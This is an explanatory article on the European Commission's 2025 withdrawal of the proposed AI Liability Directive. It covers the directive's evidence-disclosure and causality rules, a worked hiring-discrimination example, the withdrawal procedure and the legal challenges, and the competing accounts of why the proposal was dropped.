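# The European Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

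## What the AI Liability Directive would have changed for victims

On 11 February 2025, the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have governed compensation for people harmed by AI systems. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file.

A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into national law. The Commission published the proposed AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 as COM(2022) 496. It dealt with non-contractual liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm that no contract between the parties governs. In lawsuits that national law already allows, it would have changed what victims had to prove and how they could obtain the evidence. It would not have created new grounds for suing.

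### Why AI makes fault hard to prove

Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove damage, fault by the defendant (an intentional or negligent breach of duty) and a causal link between them. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so a car's owner may have to pay simply because the car was in an accident. A victim can sometimes bring several kinds of claim at once. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, gives the example of a road accident in which the victim can sue the careless driver for fault, the owner under strict liability and the carmaker for a defect in the vehicle.

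AI complicates the fault-based route because it comes between what a person did and the harm that followed. In another of the Commission's examples, a company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city, and one of them hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, injuring the baby. The vision software may have misread the scene. Its supplier may never have provided an update, or the cleaning company may never have installed it. The employee remotely supervising the fleet may have missed something, or an outsider may have attacked the sensors. An expert with the robot's logs could rule out some of these causes, but the Commission thought even the expert probably could not trace the collision to one particular input.

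The company normally has the logs, not the victim. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the safety of AI systems, requires companies to document and log how "high-risk" systems (those in listed categories, such as recruitment tools) work, but its record-keeping rules give an injured person no right to see the files. National courts have not always helped. Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) cites a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a private company keep its credit-scoring formula as a trade secret.

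Nobody knew in 2022 how large the problem was in practice. Of 227 respondents to the European Commission's public consultation, 167 agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case against opaque and complex AI. Of the 85 businesses, 35 agreed and 24 disagreed. But the Commission acknowledged that the difficulty had not yet arisen in any court case, since most of the systems it had in mind were not on the market. It defended legislating on a forecast as a way to build trust before the products arrived.

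### From strict liability to a lighter rule

The European Parliament had asked for something stronger in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a complete draft law attached. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right EPP group, led the work on it, and Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

Parliament's draft would have placed liability on operators, chiefly whoever controls the risk of running an AI system and benefits from running it. The operator of a high-risk system would have been strictly liable, even if it had taken every care or the system had acted autonomously, unless the harm was due to force majeure. It would also have had to carry insurance. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm with a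 verifiable economic loss. For all other systems, liability would still have depended on fault, but courts would have presumed fault unless the operator proved it had been diligent.

Parliament defined "high risk" by an autonomous system's potential to cause harm at random, for example to strangers in a public square. This category differed from the one later used in the AI Act. Parliament left blank the annex that was supposed to list such systems, so it is unclear whether a recruitment tool would have been included.

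In 2022 the Commission compared three options: easing the victim's burden of proof, easing it and adding strict liability with compulsory insurance for certain risky uses, or easing it and reconsidering strict liability later. It chose the third. Most of the businesses it consulted had called strict liability disproportionate, and the Commission reasoned that the AI products that might justify it were not yet widely available. It also declined to reverse the burden of proof, because it thought higher liability risks could hamper innovation. The review of strict liability was due five years after the deadline for national legislation, which was two years after the directive's entry into force. The Commission therefore might not have formally reconsidered strict liability, which was Parliament's idea, until about seven years after the directive entered into force.

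On the same day, the Commission proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers must pay for damage caused by defective products even without proof of fault. The revised rules count software as a product.

### Disclosure of evidence

Article 3 of the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have let national courts order the disclosure of evidence about a specific high-risk AI system. Courts could have directed the order at the system's provider (roughly, its developer) or at the business or public body using it.

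Someone who had already sued could have asked the court to order the disclosure of evidence. If a company outside the lawsuit held the documents, the claimant would first have had to make all proportionate attempts to get them from the defendant. A person still deciding whether to sue could also have asked for an order, which matters a good deal when the victim doesn't yet know whom to blame. That person would first have had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused, and then give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible.

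The court could have ordered disclosure only of evidence that was necessary and proportionate, for example the parts of a data set that would show a breach of the AI Act. Trade secrets would not have blocked disclosure, but the judge would have had to weigh them and could have limited who read the documents or attended the hearing. The company would have had a legal right to contest the order.

If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence concerned. For example, if a developer withheld its training-data records, the court would have presumed that its data fell short of the legal standard unless the developer produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption would not have applied to a company that only refused a victim's private request before any court was involved, or to one that was not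 the defendant in the lawsuit.

### The presumption of causality

Article 4 of the directive divided causation into two links, one from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output and one from that output to the damage. The court would have presumed the first link, but the claimant would still have had to prove the second. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) overstates this benefit by saying that the court can presume that a company's non-compliance "caused the damage". *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, accurately says that once the breach of duty is established, the claimant need not explain how the system arrived at its result.

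The presumption applied only if all of these conditions held:

1. The defendant breached a duty of care in EU or national law whose direct purpose is to prevent the damage that occurred. The claimant proves this, or the court presumes it because the defendant withheld evidence.
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
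3. The claimant proves that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

If a company ran a machine outside its permitted area and caused an accident there, that breach would probably meet the test of likely influence. Failing to register with an authority would not, because missing paperwork does not change what an AI system does.

For high-risk systems, the Commission tied fault closely to the AI Act. A claimant suing the provider had to show a breach of the Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of a system that fell short. A claimant suing the user could show that the user had ignored the instructions, failed to monitor the system or fed it irrelevant data. The Commission updated the text in July 2024 to match the final AI Act. The version circulated by the Council of the European Union (2024), where member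 states' governments negotiate, calls users "deployers" and also makes them responsible for input data that is not sufficiently representative.

In a case involving high-risk AI, a defendant could have avoided the presumption of a causal link by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to sufficient evidence and expertise to prove the link without it. This would have given companies a reason to disclose evidence. The German think tank cep objected that it was unclear what "sufficient" evidence and "reasonable" access meant, and that defendants would find it very hard to show what a claimant could obtain.

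Article 3 gave no disclosure right for systems outside the high-risk categories, and the presumption applied to those systems only where the court found it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link. The presumption applied to private individuals using AI for themselves only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

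Any defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage or by proving that something else did.

### A rejected job applicant

Digital Watch's *European Commission proposes directive on civil liability rules for AI* reported that the Commission used discrimination in AI-assisted hiring as one of the cases to promote the proposal. Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores applications, and it gives a qualified woman a score too low for an interview. She suspects that the tool marks women down. Recruitment tools are high-risk under the AI Act, so she could use both rules. The Product Liability Directive would not help her much because it does not cover harm from discrimination alone.

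In a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, imagines a university admissions system that seems to rank candidates by their grades but also weighs where they live, and so turns away people from racially mixed areas. The rejected candidates would have no easy way of finding out, and neither would the job applicant. Under the proposed directive, she could have asked the employer and the developer for their records and, if they refused, gone to court with evidence that made discrimination plausible, such as her qualifications set against the job advertisement or the similar experience of other women. If the judge was satisfied, the court's order might have covered the developer's records of how it checked the training data for bias, with limits on who could read them.

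If a job applicant sued the developer of a hiring tool, she could establish fault with records showing that the developer trained the tool on years of past hiring decisions and never made the checks that the AI Act requires. The court would also presume fault if the developer defied a disclosure order during the lawsuit. She would then argue that the skewed data was reasonably likely to have influenced her score, which a judge should not find hard to accept. If she also proved that the score harmed her, the court would presume that the developer's failure produced the low score, and she would not have to explain how the model arrived at it.

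She must still prove that harm by showing that the score kept her from getting the interview and that she suffered a loss as a result. The developer may answer that she would have scored just as badly with clean data because she lacked a licence that the post required. National law decides much of the rest, including how certain the judge must be, whether a lost chance of a job or the injury of discrimination merits compensation and how much, how liability is divided among several defendants, and how long she has to sue. Two applicants with identical evidence could therefore get different results in different member states. The proposal set only a minimum, so countries could keep or adopt rules that favoured claimants more.

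### Weak points in the drafting

Frattone considers the two rules a step forward for victims but finds the thresholds vague. The "plausibility" test for disclosure could have stopped the people it was meant to help from getting evidence. The job applicant, for example, would have needed some evidence of bias before she could request more. Judges in 27 countries could also have interpreted "excessive difficulty" differently, which would have undermined the directive's aim of bringing national rules closer together.

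The directive also lacked a common definition of fault, which Mindy Duffourc, in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, regards as its basic omission. When a black-box medical system harms a patient, it is often unclear who, if anyone, was at fault, and without fault there is nothing to link to the system's output. The European Commission deliberately left fault undefined because its meaning varies considerably between member states and the new rules had to fit into all of their legal systems. The objection is weaker for claims against providers of high-risk systems, whose duties the AI Act spells out, than for cases where a judge has only a general standard of reasonable care to apply.

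The most damaging flaw for the job applicant is in recital 15, a paragraph of the preamble that excludes harm following from a human assessment where the AI system only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a doctor who acts on an AI system's suggested diagnosis has still made a decision, which a court can examine like any other. Frattone replies that people often rely heavily on such advice without scrutinising it. If a recruiter glances at the applicant's score and clicks "reject", the defendant can argue that a human assessment caused the harm and that neither rule applies.

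Case law might have narrowed the exclusion for AI systems that only give advice. Frattone suggests that courts could have drawn on *Schufa*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scoring, to hold that harm is not "caused by a human assessment" when the AI system's advice substantially shaped that assessment. The directive would then have covered a case in which a recruiter simply followed the score. The argument is reasonable, but *Schufa* concerned data protection law, and a court would have had to apply its reasoning to a text that expressly excluded advice-only systems. The Commission left the exclusion in place when it updated the proposal in July 2024, some seven months after the judgment.

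## How the proposal was withdrawn, from February to October 2025

The Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, and it can withdraw a proposal while Parliament and the Council are still working on it. It first lists the proposal among those it intends to withdraw, in Annex IV of its work programme, the yearly plan of new, pending and abandoned legislation. Parliament and the Council then have time to react before the Commissioners decide at one of their meetings. A notice in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, makes the withdrawal formal.

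The consultation is part of a 2016 agreement between the three institutions. *2025 Commission work programme* (Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission must give reasons for a withdrawal and consult the other two institutions properly. In February 2025 the Commission invited them to send their views before it decided. Its list of planned withdrawals had 37 proposals, compared with six in the previous year's programme and one the year before. A footnote said the Commission would decide "within six months", or by about 11 August. Until then, the AI Liability Directive was still pending.

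### The entry in Annex IV

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) listed AI liability as item 32 in Annex IV. The entry's one-sentence explanation was that there was "no foreseeable agreement" and that the Commission would assess whether to table another proposal or choose "another type of approach".

The Commission used exactly the same words for its 2023 proposal on standard-essential patents, which cover technologies such as 5G and Wi-Fi that other companies need to license. It used nearly the same words for two much older proposals, on the euro area's representation at the International Monetary Fund and on trade in wild animals and plants. The promise to consider a replacement was therefore a stock phrase and is weak evidence that the Commission had a new AI liability law in mind.

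The Commission was more specific about some of the other proposals. It described six as blocked, with further progress unlikely, and said it expected no first-reading agreement between Parliament and the Council on a fisheries proposal. For AI liability, it did not say which parties could not agree. Frattone, writing on Verfassungsblog, took it to mean the member states, but the entry doesn't mention them.

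### The leaked draft

The European Commission added the directive late to its list of proposals to withdraw. A leaked draft of the annexes to its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), marked "sensitive until adoption", had AI liability as item 57 in Annex III. Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke describe that annex as the pending proposals that Parliament and the Council are supposed to adopt as a priority. So at the time of the draft, the Commission planned for them to finish the directive.

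The draft is undated but probably from January or early February 2025, because the most recent proposals in it are from 10 December 2024 and it already has the 2025 document number of the final version. It lists 28 withdrawals under the note "Additional files under consideration will be added".

Between the draft and the final version, the Commission added eleven proposals to the withdrawal list and removed two. The table shows the status of some of these proposals at each stage.

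| Proposal | Leaked draft | Final annexes, 11 February 2025 | Official Journal notice, 6 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Pending | Planned withdrawal | Withdrawn |
| Standard-essential patents | Pending | Planned withdrawal | Withdrawn |
| Financial data access | Planned withdrawal | Pending | Not on the list |
| End of seasonal clock changes | Planned withdrawal | Pending | Not on the list |
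| Equal treatment (2008) | On neither list | Planned withdrawal | Not on the list |
| **Total withdrawals** | **28** | **37** | **32** |

Nine of the eleven additions had been on neither list in the draft, presumably because they were among the files "under consideration". A directive on traineeships and a tax on financial transactions were also missing from both lists, but the Commission kept them as pending. AI liability and patents were the only two proposals it moved from the pending list to the withdrawal list.

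The reasons changed too. In the draft, the Commission called 13 proposals "obsolete" and saw "no foreseeable agreement" on 14. It described the remaining one, a regulation on access to customers' financial data, as "Not aligned with Commission's current objectives", explaining that the regulation would burden financial companies and so go against simplification, its programme of reducing legal burdens on business. In the final version, the financial data regulation was pending again and the Commission gave only the other two reasons, "obsolete" for 15 proposals and "no foreseeable agreement" for 22.

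The Commission had thus been prepared, at least in a draft, to cite the burden on business as its reason for dropping a law. It did not cite that reason for the AI Liability Directive. This is only slight evidence that the burden played no part, since the Commission may have decided to stop citing it for any proposal.

The Commission chose which stalled proposals to withdraw. In the draft, it wanted to drop its 2018 proposal to end seasonal clock changes because nobody had discussed it since 2019 and it expected no agreement, but it decided in the final version to keep the proposal.

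The two versions do not show who asked for AI liability to be added to the list, or why. They also do not show whether it was added weeks before 11 February or at the last minute, so the draft cannot establish whether the speeches at the Paris summit influenced the change.

### From consultation to decision

After the Commission adopted the programme on 11 February, Maroš Šefčovič, the Commissioner for relations with the other institutions, presented it to Parliament and to national ministers. Parliament's committee chairs began collecting the committees' views, which they planned to discuss on 1 April.

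On 18 March a Commission official told Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee (IMCO), which was preparing an opinion on the directive, that the Commission would decide by August whether to withdraw it. According to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025), the official said the Commission was waiting for the views of Parliament and the member states and would then "carefully think about the withdrawal". The Commission had also indicated that it might keep the proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it over the following year. This condition was demanding because Parliament was divided and the member states had not yet discussed the planned withdrawal, even at working-party level.

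The Legal Affairs committee (JURI), which led Parliament's work on the directive, invited Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, for 9 April and questioned her at length about the withdrawal. Agence Europe ran its report under the headline *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*. Parliament as a whole never united to defend the directive. The legal news service MLex, in *European Parliament looks set to ditch AI liability, patents bills*, reported that Parliament looked increasingly likely not to oppose the withdrawal of either bill after a move by the EPP, its largest group.

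The Commissioners approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, within the six months they had set themselves. The formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), followed on 6 October. Accounts of the withdrawal differ on its date because of this gap. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), for example, came out in early August, two months before the notice.

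The Commission gave no new reasons in October and referred readers back to Annex IV, so after five months of consultation the published explanation for withdrawing the directive was still the one sentence from February. A week later, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent the list of withdrawn proposals to national delegations without comment, in an information note titled *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

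### Why 37 became 32

Five of the 37 proposals were missing from the October notice. The Commission had already said in Annex IV that it would withdraw two of them, on returning migrants and on fishing in the southern Indian Ocean, when it presented new proposals on those subjects. The other three concerned airport slots, changes to the funding of several EU programmes, and equal treatment regardless of religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. The Commission gave no reason in the notice for leaving these three out.

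Being listed in Annex IV did not make withdrawal certain. Of the five proposals, the equal treatment proposal shows this most clearly. It dated from 2008, and the Commission had described it in February as blocked, but did not withdraw it in October. The Commission could have kept the AI Liability Directive as well.

### The legal limits on withdrawal

The EU treaties give the Commission the right to propose laws and to amend its proposals, but they do not explicitly give it the right to withdraw them. The Court of Justice settled whether it has that right on 14 April 2015, in *Council v Commission* (C-409/13).

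The dispute was about financial assistance to countries outside the EU that were struggling to pay for imports and service their debts. The Commission had proposed a general regulation that would let it approve such assistance itself. Parliament and the Council wanted to keep passing a separate law for each country. The Commission withdrew its proposal, and the Council sued with the support of ten member states.

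The Court held that the power to propose a law includes the power to withdraw it. It also held that this power is not a veto over legislation, as the EU law scholar Steve Peers (2015) explained. In his account, the Commission must give Parliament and the Council its reasons, with "cogent evidence or arguments", and they can ask the Court to annul the decision. Ankersmit (2015), in *Curtailing the Commission’s right to withdraw*, noted that the judges also examined whether the withdrawal was justified on its merits, so a challenger can attack the substance of a decision as well as the procedure. The Council still lost, because the Court accepted that the changes Parliament and the Council wanted would have defeated the purpose of the proposal.

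The Commission also can no longer withdraw a proposal once the Council has approved Parliament's first-reading position, because the law is then adopted. It cannot withdraw one at second or third reading either, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), because Parliament and the Council are then formally working from their own positions and not from the Commission's proposal.

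This limit did not prevent the Commission from withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, which had not got past Parliament's committees. The duty to give reasons was a more promising ground for a challenge. Frattone thought in May 2025 that the Court would probably uphold a withdrawal unless the justification was inadequate, and the Commission's justification was weak, a single sentence without supporting evidence. The 2015 judgment is an imperfect guide to how much evidence the Commission needed, because in that case it objected to what Parliament and the Council were about to agree on, whereas in 2025 it predicted that they would not agree at all.

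### The lawsuits

Parliament took the Commission to court over the withdrawal of the patents proposal, but not over that of the AI Liability Directive. It filed case C-727/25 on 14 November 2025, and its members voted to back the lawsuit on 25 November by 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions (Genovese, 2025, *European Parliament to take Commission to court over technology patents*). There is no sign that the Council challenged either withdrawal.

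Parliament's choice may have depended on how far each proposal had advanced. It had already adopted its position on the patents regulation, so the withdrawal discarded finished work, while its committees had not yet voted on AI liability. The EPP member Marion Walsmann told Genovese that the case was meant to clarify whether the Commission could drop legislation that Parliament and the member states were still discussing.

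*Action brought on 14 November 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) summarises Parliament's two arguments. Parliament first argues that the Commission ended the legislative process too early, without legitimate grounds backed by the "cogent evidence and arguments" that the 2015 judgment requires, and so intruded on the powers of Parliament and the Council. It also argues that the Commission breached its duty of sincere cooperation by paying too little regard to Parliament's concerns and not making its reasons clear. MLex considers the bar high because Parliament must prove that the Commission broke specific treaty obligations.

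A win for Parliament would not bring back the AI Liability Directive. Parliament is asking the Court to annul only the decision on patents, and the treaties' two-month deadline for challenging the AI liability withdrawal has long passed. But because the Commission gave the same reason for both withdrawals, the judgment could still show whether its explanation for dropping the directive was legally sufficient.

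In July 2025 Tiemo Wölken, a German MEP from the centre-left S&D group, announced a separate lawsuit against the Commission for a lack of transparency over both withdrawals. He had asked it several times for official documents, according to Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive*. The case, T-662/25, reached the EU's General Court on 26 September. Wölken argues that the Commission refused access on the grounds that its decision was still in progress, when it had already withdrawn the proposal, and that it failed to identify and keep all the relevant papers. However, the policy database Digital Policy Alert mentions only the patents file in *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation*, so it is unclear whether the case still covers AI liability. If it does, it could produce internal records of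 how the directive moved from the pending list to the withdrawal list.

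## Why the Commission dropped the proposal

The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it foresaw no agreement. Several governments and much of industry thought existing law, including the revised Product Liability Directive, already made the proposal unnecessary. Critics of the withdrawal blamed the Commission's drive to cut regulation or pressure from the Trump administration.

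### Deadlock

In *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Sasdelli describes EU governments' diplomats as indifferent to the directive. Serious work on it had to wait until Parliament and the Council had finished the AI Act. Hungary, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024, then asked governments for written comments.

On 17 October 2024, the Council of the EU circulated replies from fourteen governments in *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). France recalled that most member states had expressed "major reservations" about continuing at a working-party meeting on 17 May. Only France asked outright that talks not resume. In its view, the proposal solved no clearly identified problem, and its many exceptions could make fair compensation harder to get. Finland "strongly" opposed letting people request evidence before they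 had sued, and could not support Article 3. Sweden wanted to delete the presumption of causality because Swedish judges weigh evidence freely.

Other governments complained that the directive would do too little for victims. Belgium pointed out that the presumption covered only one of the two causal links. It also objected to the exclusion for systems that only give advice, which companies could exploit by having staff approve the output without checking it. The Netherlands supported the directive's goals but thought its conditions would increase the burden of proof on Dutch claimants. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed after the software recognised it. The claimant would have to prove that the software was to blame before the presumption could help.

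A redraft could in principle have met these objections, and Hungary attempted one. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), dated 25 October, cut Article 4 to a few lines. It removed the distinction between high-risk and other AI systems, along with two exceptions that the Dutch had asked to delete. The new text was closer to the Dutch position but further from that of Denmark, which had wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems.

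The working party discussed the redraft on 11 November. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that a large share of governments said they saw no added value in the directive, and that France, Italy and Denmark were particularly vocal in trying to stop it. Italy had taken a milder position in writing a few weeks earlier, accepting that the presumption could stay if it did not become disguised strict liability.

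Commission representatives gave much the same account after the announcement. Šefčovič told journalists that the proposals on the withdrawal list were "stuck sometimes for many years" and that he doubted they would progress in 2025 (Kroet, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). On 18 February Ioana Mazilescu, deputy head of a digital unit in the Commission's justice department, told IMCO that the withdrawal was mainly due to the difficulties of the file (Sasdelli). Jozef Síkela, the Commissioner for international partnerships, said in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that nobody had expected Parliament and the Council to agree soon.

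The governments' own comments, written months before the withdrawal, are good evidence of that reluctance but weaker evidence that agreement was impossible. Much of the delay came from waiting for the AI Act, and governments had discussed the updated text for only a few months, at a technical level. The Council can adopt such a law without unanimity, and ministers never voted on this one, so it is unclear whether its opponents could have blocked it. Parliament had not adopted a position either, so the two institutions had not begun negotiating.

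There were also signs that work would continue. According to Parliament's file, Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings from January to June 2025, had expressed interest in pursuing the proposal. This does not mean that Poland supported the text, and Rissanen's *EU drops AI Liability Directive* lists the country among the governments that backed the withdrawal.

Voss, now Parliament's rapporteur for the directive, had begun consulting industry on its scope in February, days before the announcement. He planned to publish his draft report on 4 June 2025, with a JURI vote in January 2026 and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. On that timetable, Parliament and the Council could not have agreed in 2025 even if every government had been willing. The Commission was right that no agreement was close, but it could not infer from the timetable that one would never come.

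### Opposition in Parliament

Voss might not have won a majority in Parliament, which had overwhelmingly backed strict liability in 2020 but was split by early 2025. The centre-left, the left and the Greens wanted to continue with the directive, while the centre-right and conservative groups broadly favoured scrapping it, according to Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules*. Voss was therefore at odds with many of his EPP colleagues.

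The division was already visible when IMCO debated the directive on 28 January 2025, two weeks before the announcement. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish MEP from the conservative ECR group drafting the committee's opinion, rejected the text and said new legislation would harm business. Voss defended it but said "we will consider dropping it" if it could not add value for businesses, consumers or member states, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

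Złotowski's draft opinion, published that January, called the directive "premature and unnecessary". IMCO did not adopt the opinion until 20 May, when it voted 32 to 15 in favour (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). The adopted opinion asked JURI to propose rejecting the directive.

The May vote cannot have caused the February announcement, but it may have made the Commissioners more confident when they approved the withdrawal in July. The January draft could have influenced the February decision, but it committed only Złotowski. A week after the announcement, IMCO's political group coordinators voted to keep working on liability rules. According to *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025), the EPP's Andreas Schwab wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and reconsider liability two years later.

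### Redundancy

Opponents of the directive often argued that victims did not need it. Svenja Hahn, a German MEP from the liberal Renew group, told IMCO in January that many stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover. In April she said that product liability and national tort law (the general law on compensation for harm) were enough (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). Aura Salla, a Finnish EPP member, called the directive flawed and unnecessary, according to Rissanen.

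IMCO made the same argument in its opinion. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*, the committee argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive had made the proposal redundant. It also objected that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios and had no market data.

The AI Liability Directive overlapped with the revised Product Liability Directive, which also lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence once a claimant has sued. The Hungarian presidency noted that the AI Liability Directive would have extended this help to people still deciding whether to sue. Austria questioned the AI Liability Directive's practical significance alongside the product liability rules because it thought the relief for victims was so small.

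France and Sweden added that their courts could already order companies to hand over evidence, in some cases before a lawsuit. But the other replies to the Hungarian questionnaire show that victims elsewhere had less help. Belgium had no procedure for gathering evidence before a lawsuit, and Austria and Lithuania generally did not allow it. In Finland, a victim who sued the wrong company would have to pay its legal costs and could not recover them from the right one. The directive would therefore have changed little for claimants in France but given those in Belgium and Lithuania a new right. Belgium and Lithuania still objected that the disclosure rules did not fit their own procedures.

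Parliament's research service had studied the proposal at JURI's request. Its September 2024 impact assessment criticised the Commission for insufficiently analysing the policy options, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*. But it did not recommend dropping the directive. It proposed extending it to software in general and to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many purposes. It also considered combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended turning the directive into a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state.

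According to LexBlog, the researchers were concerned about harms including discrimination, violations of personality rights, damage to property used for business and purely financial loss. When they presented the study to JURI in January 2025, they also warned that language models such as those behind ChatGPT might fall outside the Product Liability Directive, Kroet reported.

The study undermined the claim that product liability law was enough, but its proposals may have made agreement harder. Denmark cited the idea of a software liability law as a reason not to go beyond the presumption of causality. Latvia cited the study to support considering strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits.

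Bertuzzi (2024), in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*, reported that several governments questioned the whole rationale of the proposal, partly because it overlapped with product liability law. The overlap helps explain their reluctance, but it is weaker evidence that victims did not need the directive. The objection holds for a person injured by a defective robot, but not for a rejected job applicant, whom product liability law would hardly help.

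### Deregulation and lobbying

The Commission announced the withdrawal in a work programme designed to reduce burdens on business. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the Paris summit that "we have to make it easier, we have to cut red tape", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She was speaking about the AI Act, which she defended in the same passage as a single set of safety rules replacing 27 national ones. Her speech is evidence of the Commission's general direction, but not of why it dropped this proposal.

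On the evening of the announcement, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* that Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, had "strongly pushed" for the withdrawal as part of the effort to simplify rules for business. Another Commissioner, Michael McGrath, was responsible for the proposal but was "not fully invested in defending the file".

Virkkunen's explanation a few days later fits this report. She told the *Financial Times* that the Commission was dropping the proposal to boost competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Annex IV of the work programme did not give this reason. It attributed the withdrawal to a stalled negotiation, so the Commission gave two different explanations within a week.

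When JURI questioned her on 9 April, Virkkunen said the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its digital rules before proposing new ones. She also said she preferred regulations, arguing that a directive would not have produced uniform rules because each member state would have implemented it differently. This is a better argument for rewriting the proposal than for withdrawing it. The Commission had chosen a directive in 2022, and it did not propose a regulation in its place, although Parliament's researchers had already recommended one.

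Two German members of JURI disputed the case for deregulation. Voss replied at the hearing that liability rules were needed regardless of the trend towards simplification. Sergey Lagodinsky, from the Greens, said he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal. Later that month, he wrote in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025) that he shared the aim of cutting red tape but thought scrapping the directive would cause the same harm to innovation and investment that the Commission wanted to avoid.

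Voss went further and told IAPP that the "sudden U-turn" was probably due to industry lobbyists who saw any liability rules as an existential threat. He said "Big Tech firms are terrified" of being held accountable for the harm their AI systems cause.

Companies and their associations lobbied on the directive. In *Updated key messages on AILD*, Insurance Europe, the insurance industry's European federation, called for the directive to be withdrawn if it added nothing to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. Technology companies had urged the EU to move cautiously, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*. Hahn's remark in January that many stakeholders wanted the proposal withdrawn shows that some had asked for this before the Commission announced it.

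None of this establishes that lobbying changed the Commission's mind. Voss offered his account as the likely answer and cited no meeting or document. Industry also made arguments that governments had put forward independently, such as the overlap with product liability. *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit* (Coulter, 2025) quotes a statement by CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, welcoming the withdrawal as a response to "serious concerns" among companies, several governments and MEPs. The association had reason to present its view as widely shared, but the Council's records support its claim about the member states.

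### American pressure

US Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit on the morning of 11 February, and news of the withdrawal came out later that day. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*) and that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies (CBS News).

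According to IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, he singled out the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. Both EU laws were already in force. His general complaint about regulation would cover liability rules, but IAPP does not list them among his specific targets.

The same day, the news site Euractiv published an article headlined *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025), which placed the decision "in the wake of" criticism at the summit. A week later, Brando Benifei, an Italian S&D member who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said in a statement that pressure was coming "not only" from industry but also from "global allies". His colleague Marc Angel read the statement to IMCO.

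Virkkunen denied in her *Financial Times* interview that the Commission had acted under pressure from the Trump administration. Her denial is not strong evidence, since she was unlikely to admit it. But the evidence for American pressure is mainly the order of events, and the speech alone is an unlikely cause because the Commission would have had to change its programme within hours. The Commission did add the directive to the withdrawal list late, but it could have done so days or weeks before the speech.

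US officials could also have pressed the Commission privately before the summit, or the Commission could have anticipated American complaints without a specific demand. Frattone, writing on Verfassungsblog, accepts that US opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. France, Italy and Denmark resisted it in November 2024, before both the summit and Trump's return to office in January 2025, which supports her point.

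### How the explanations fit together

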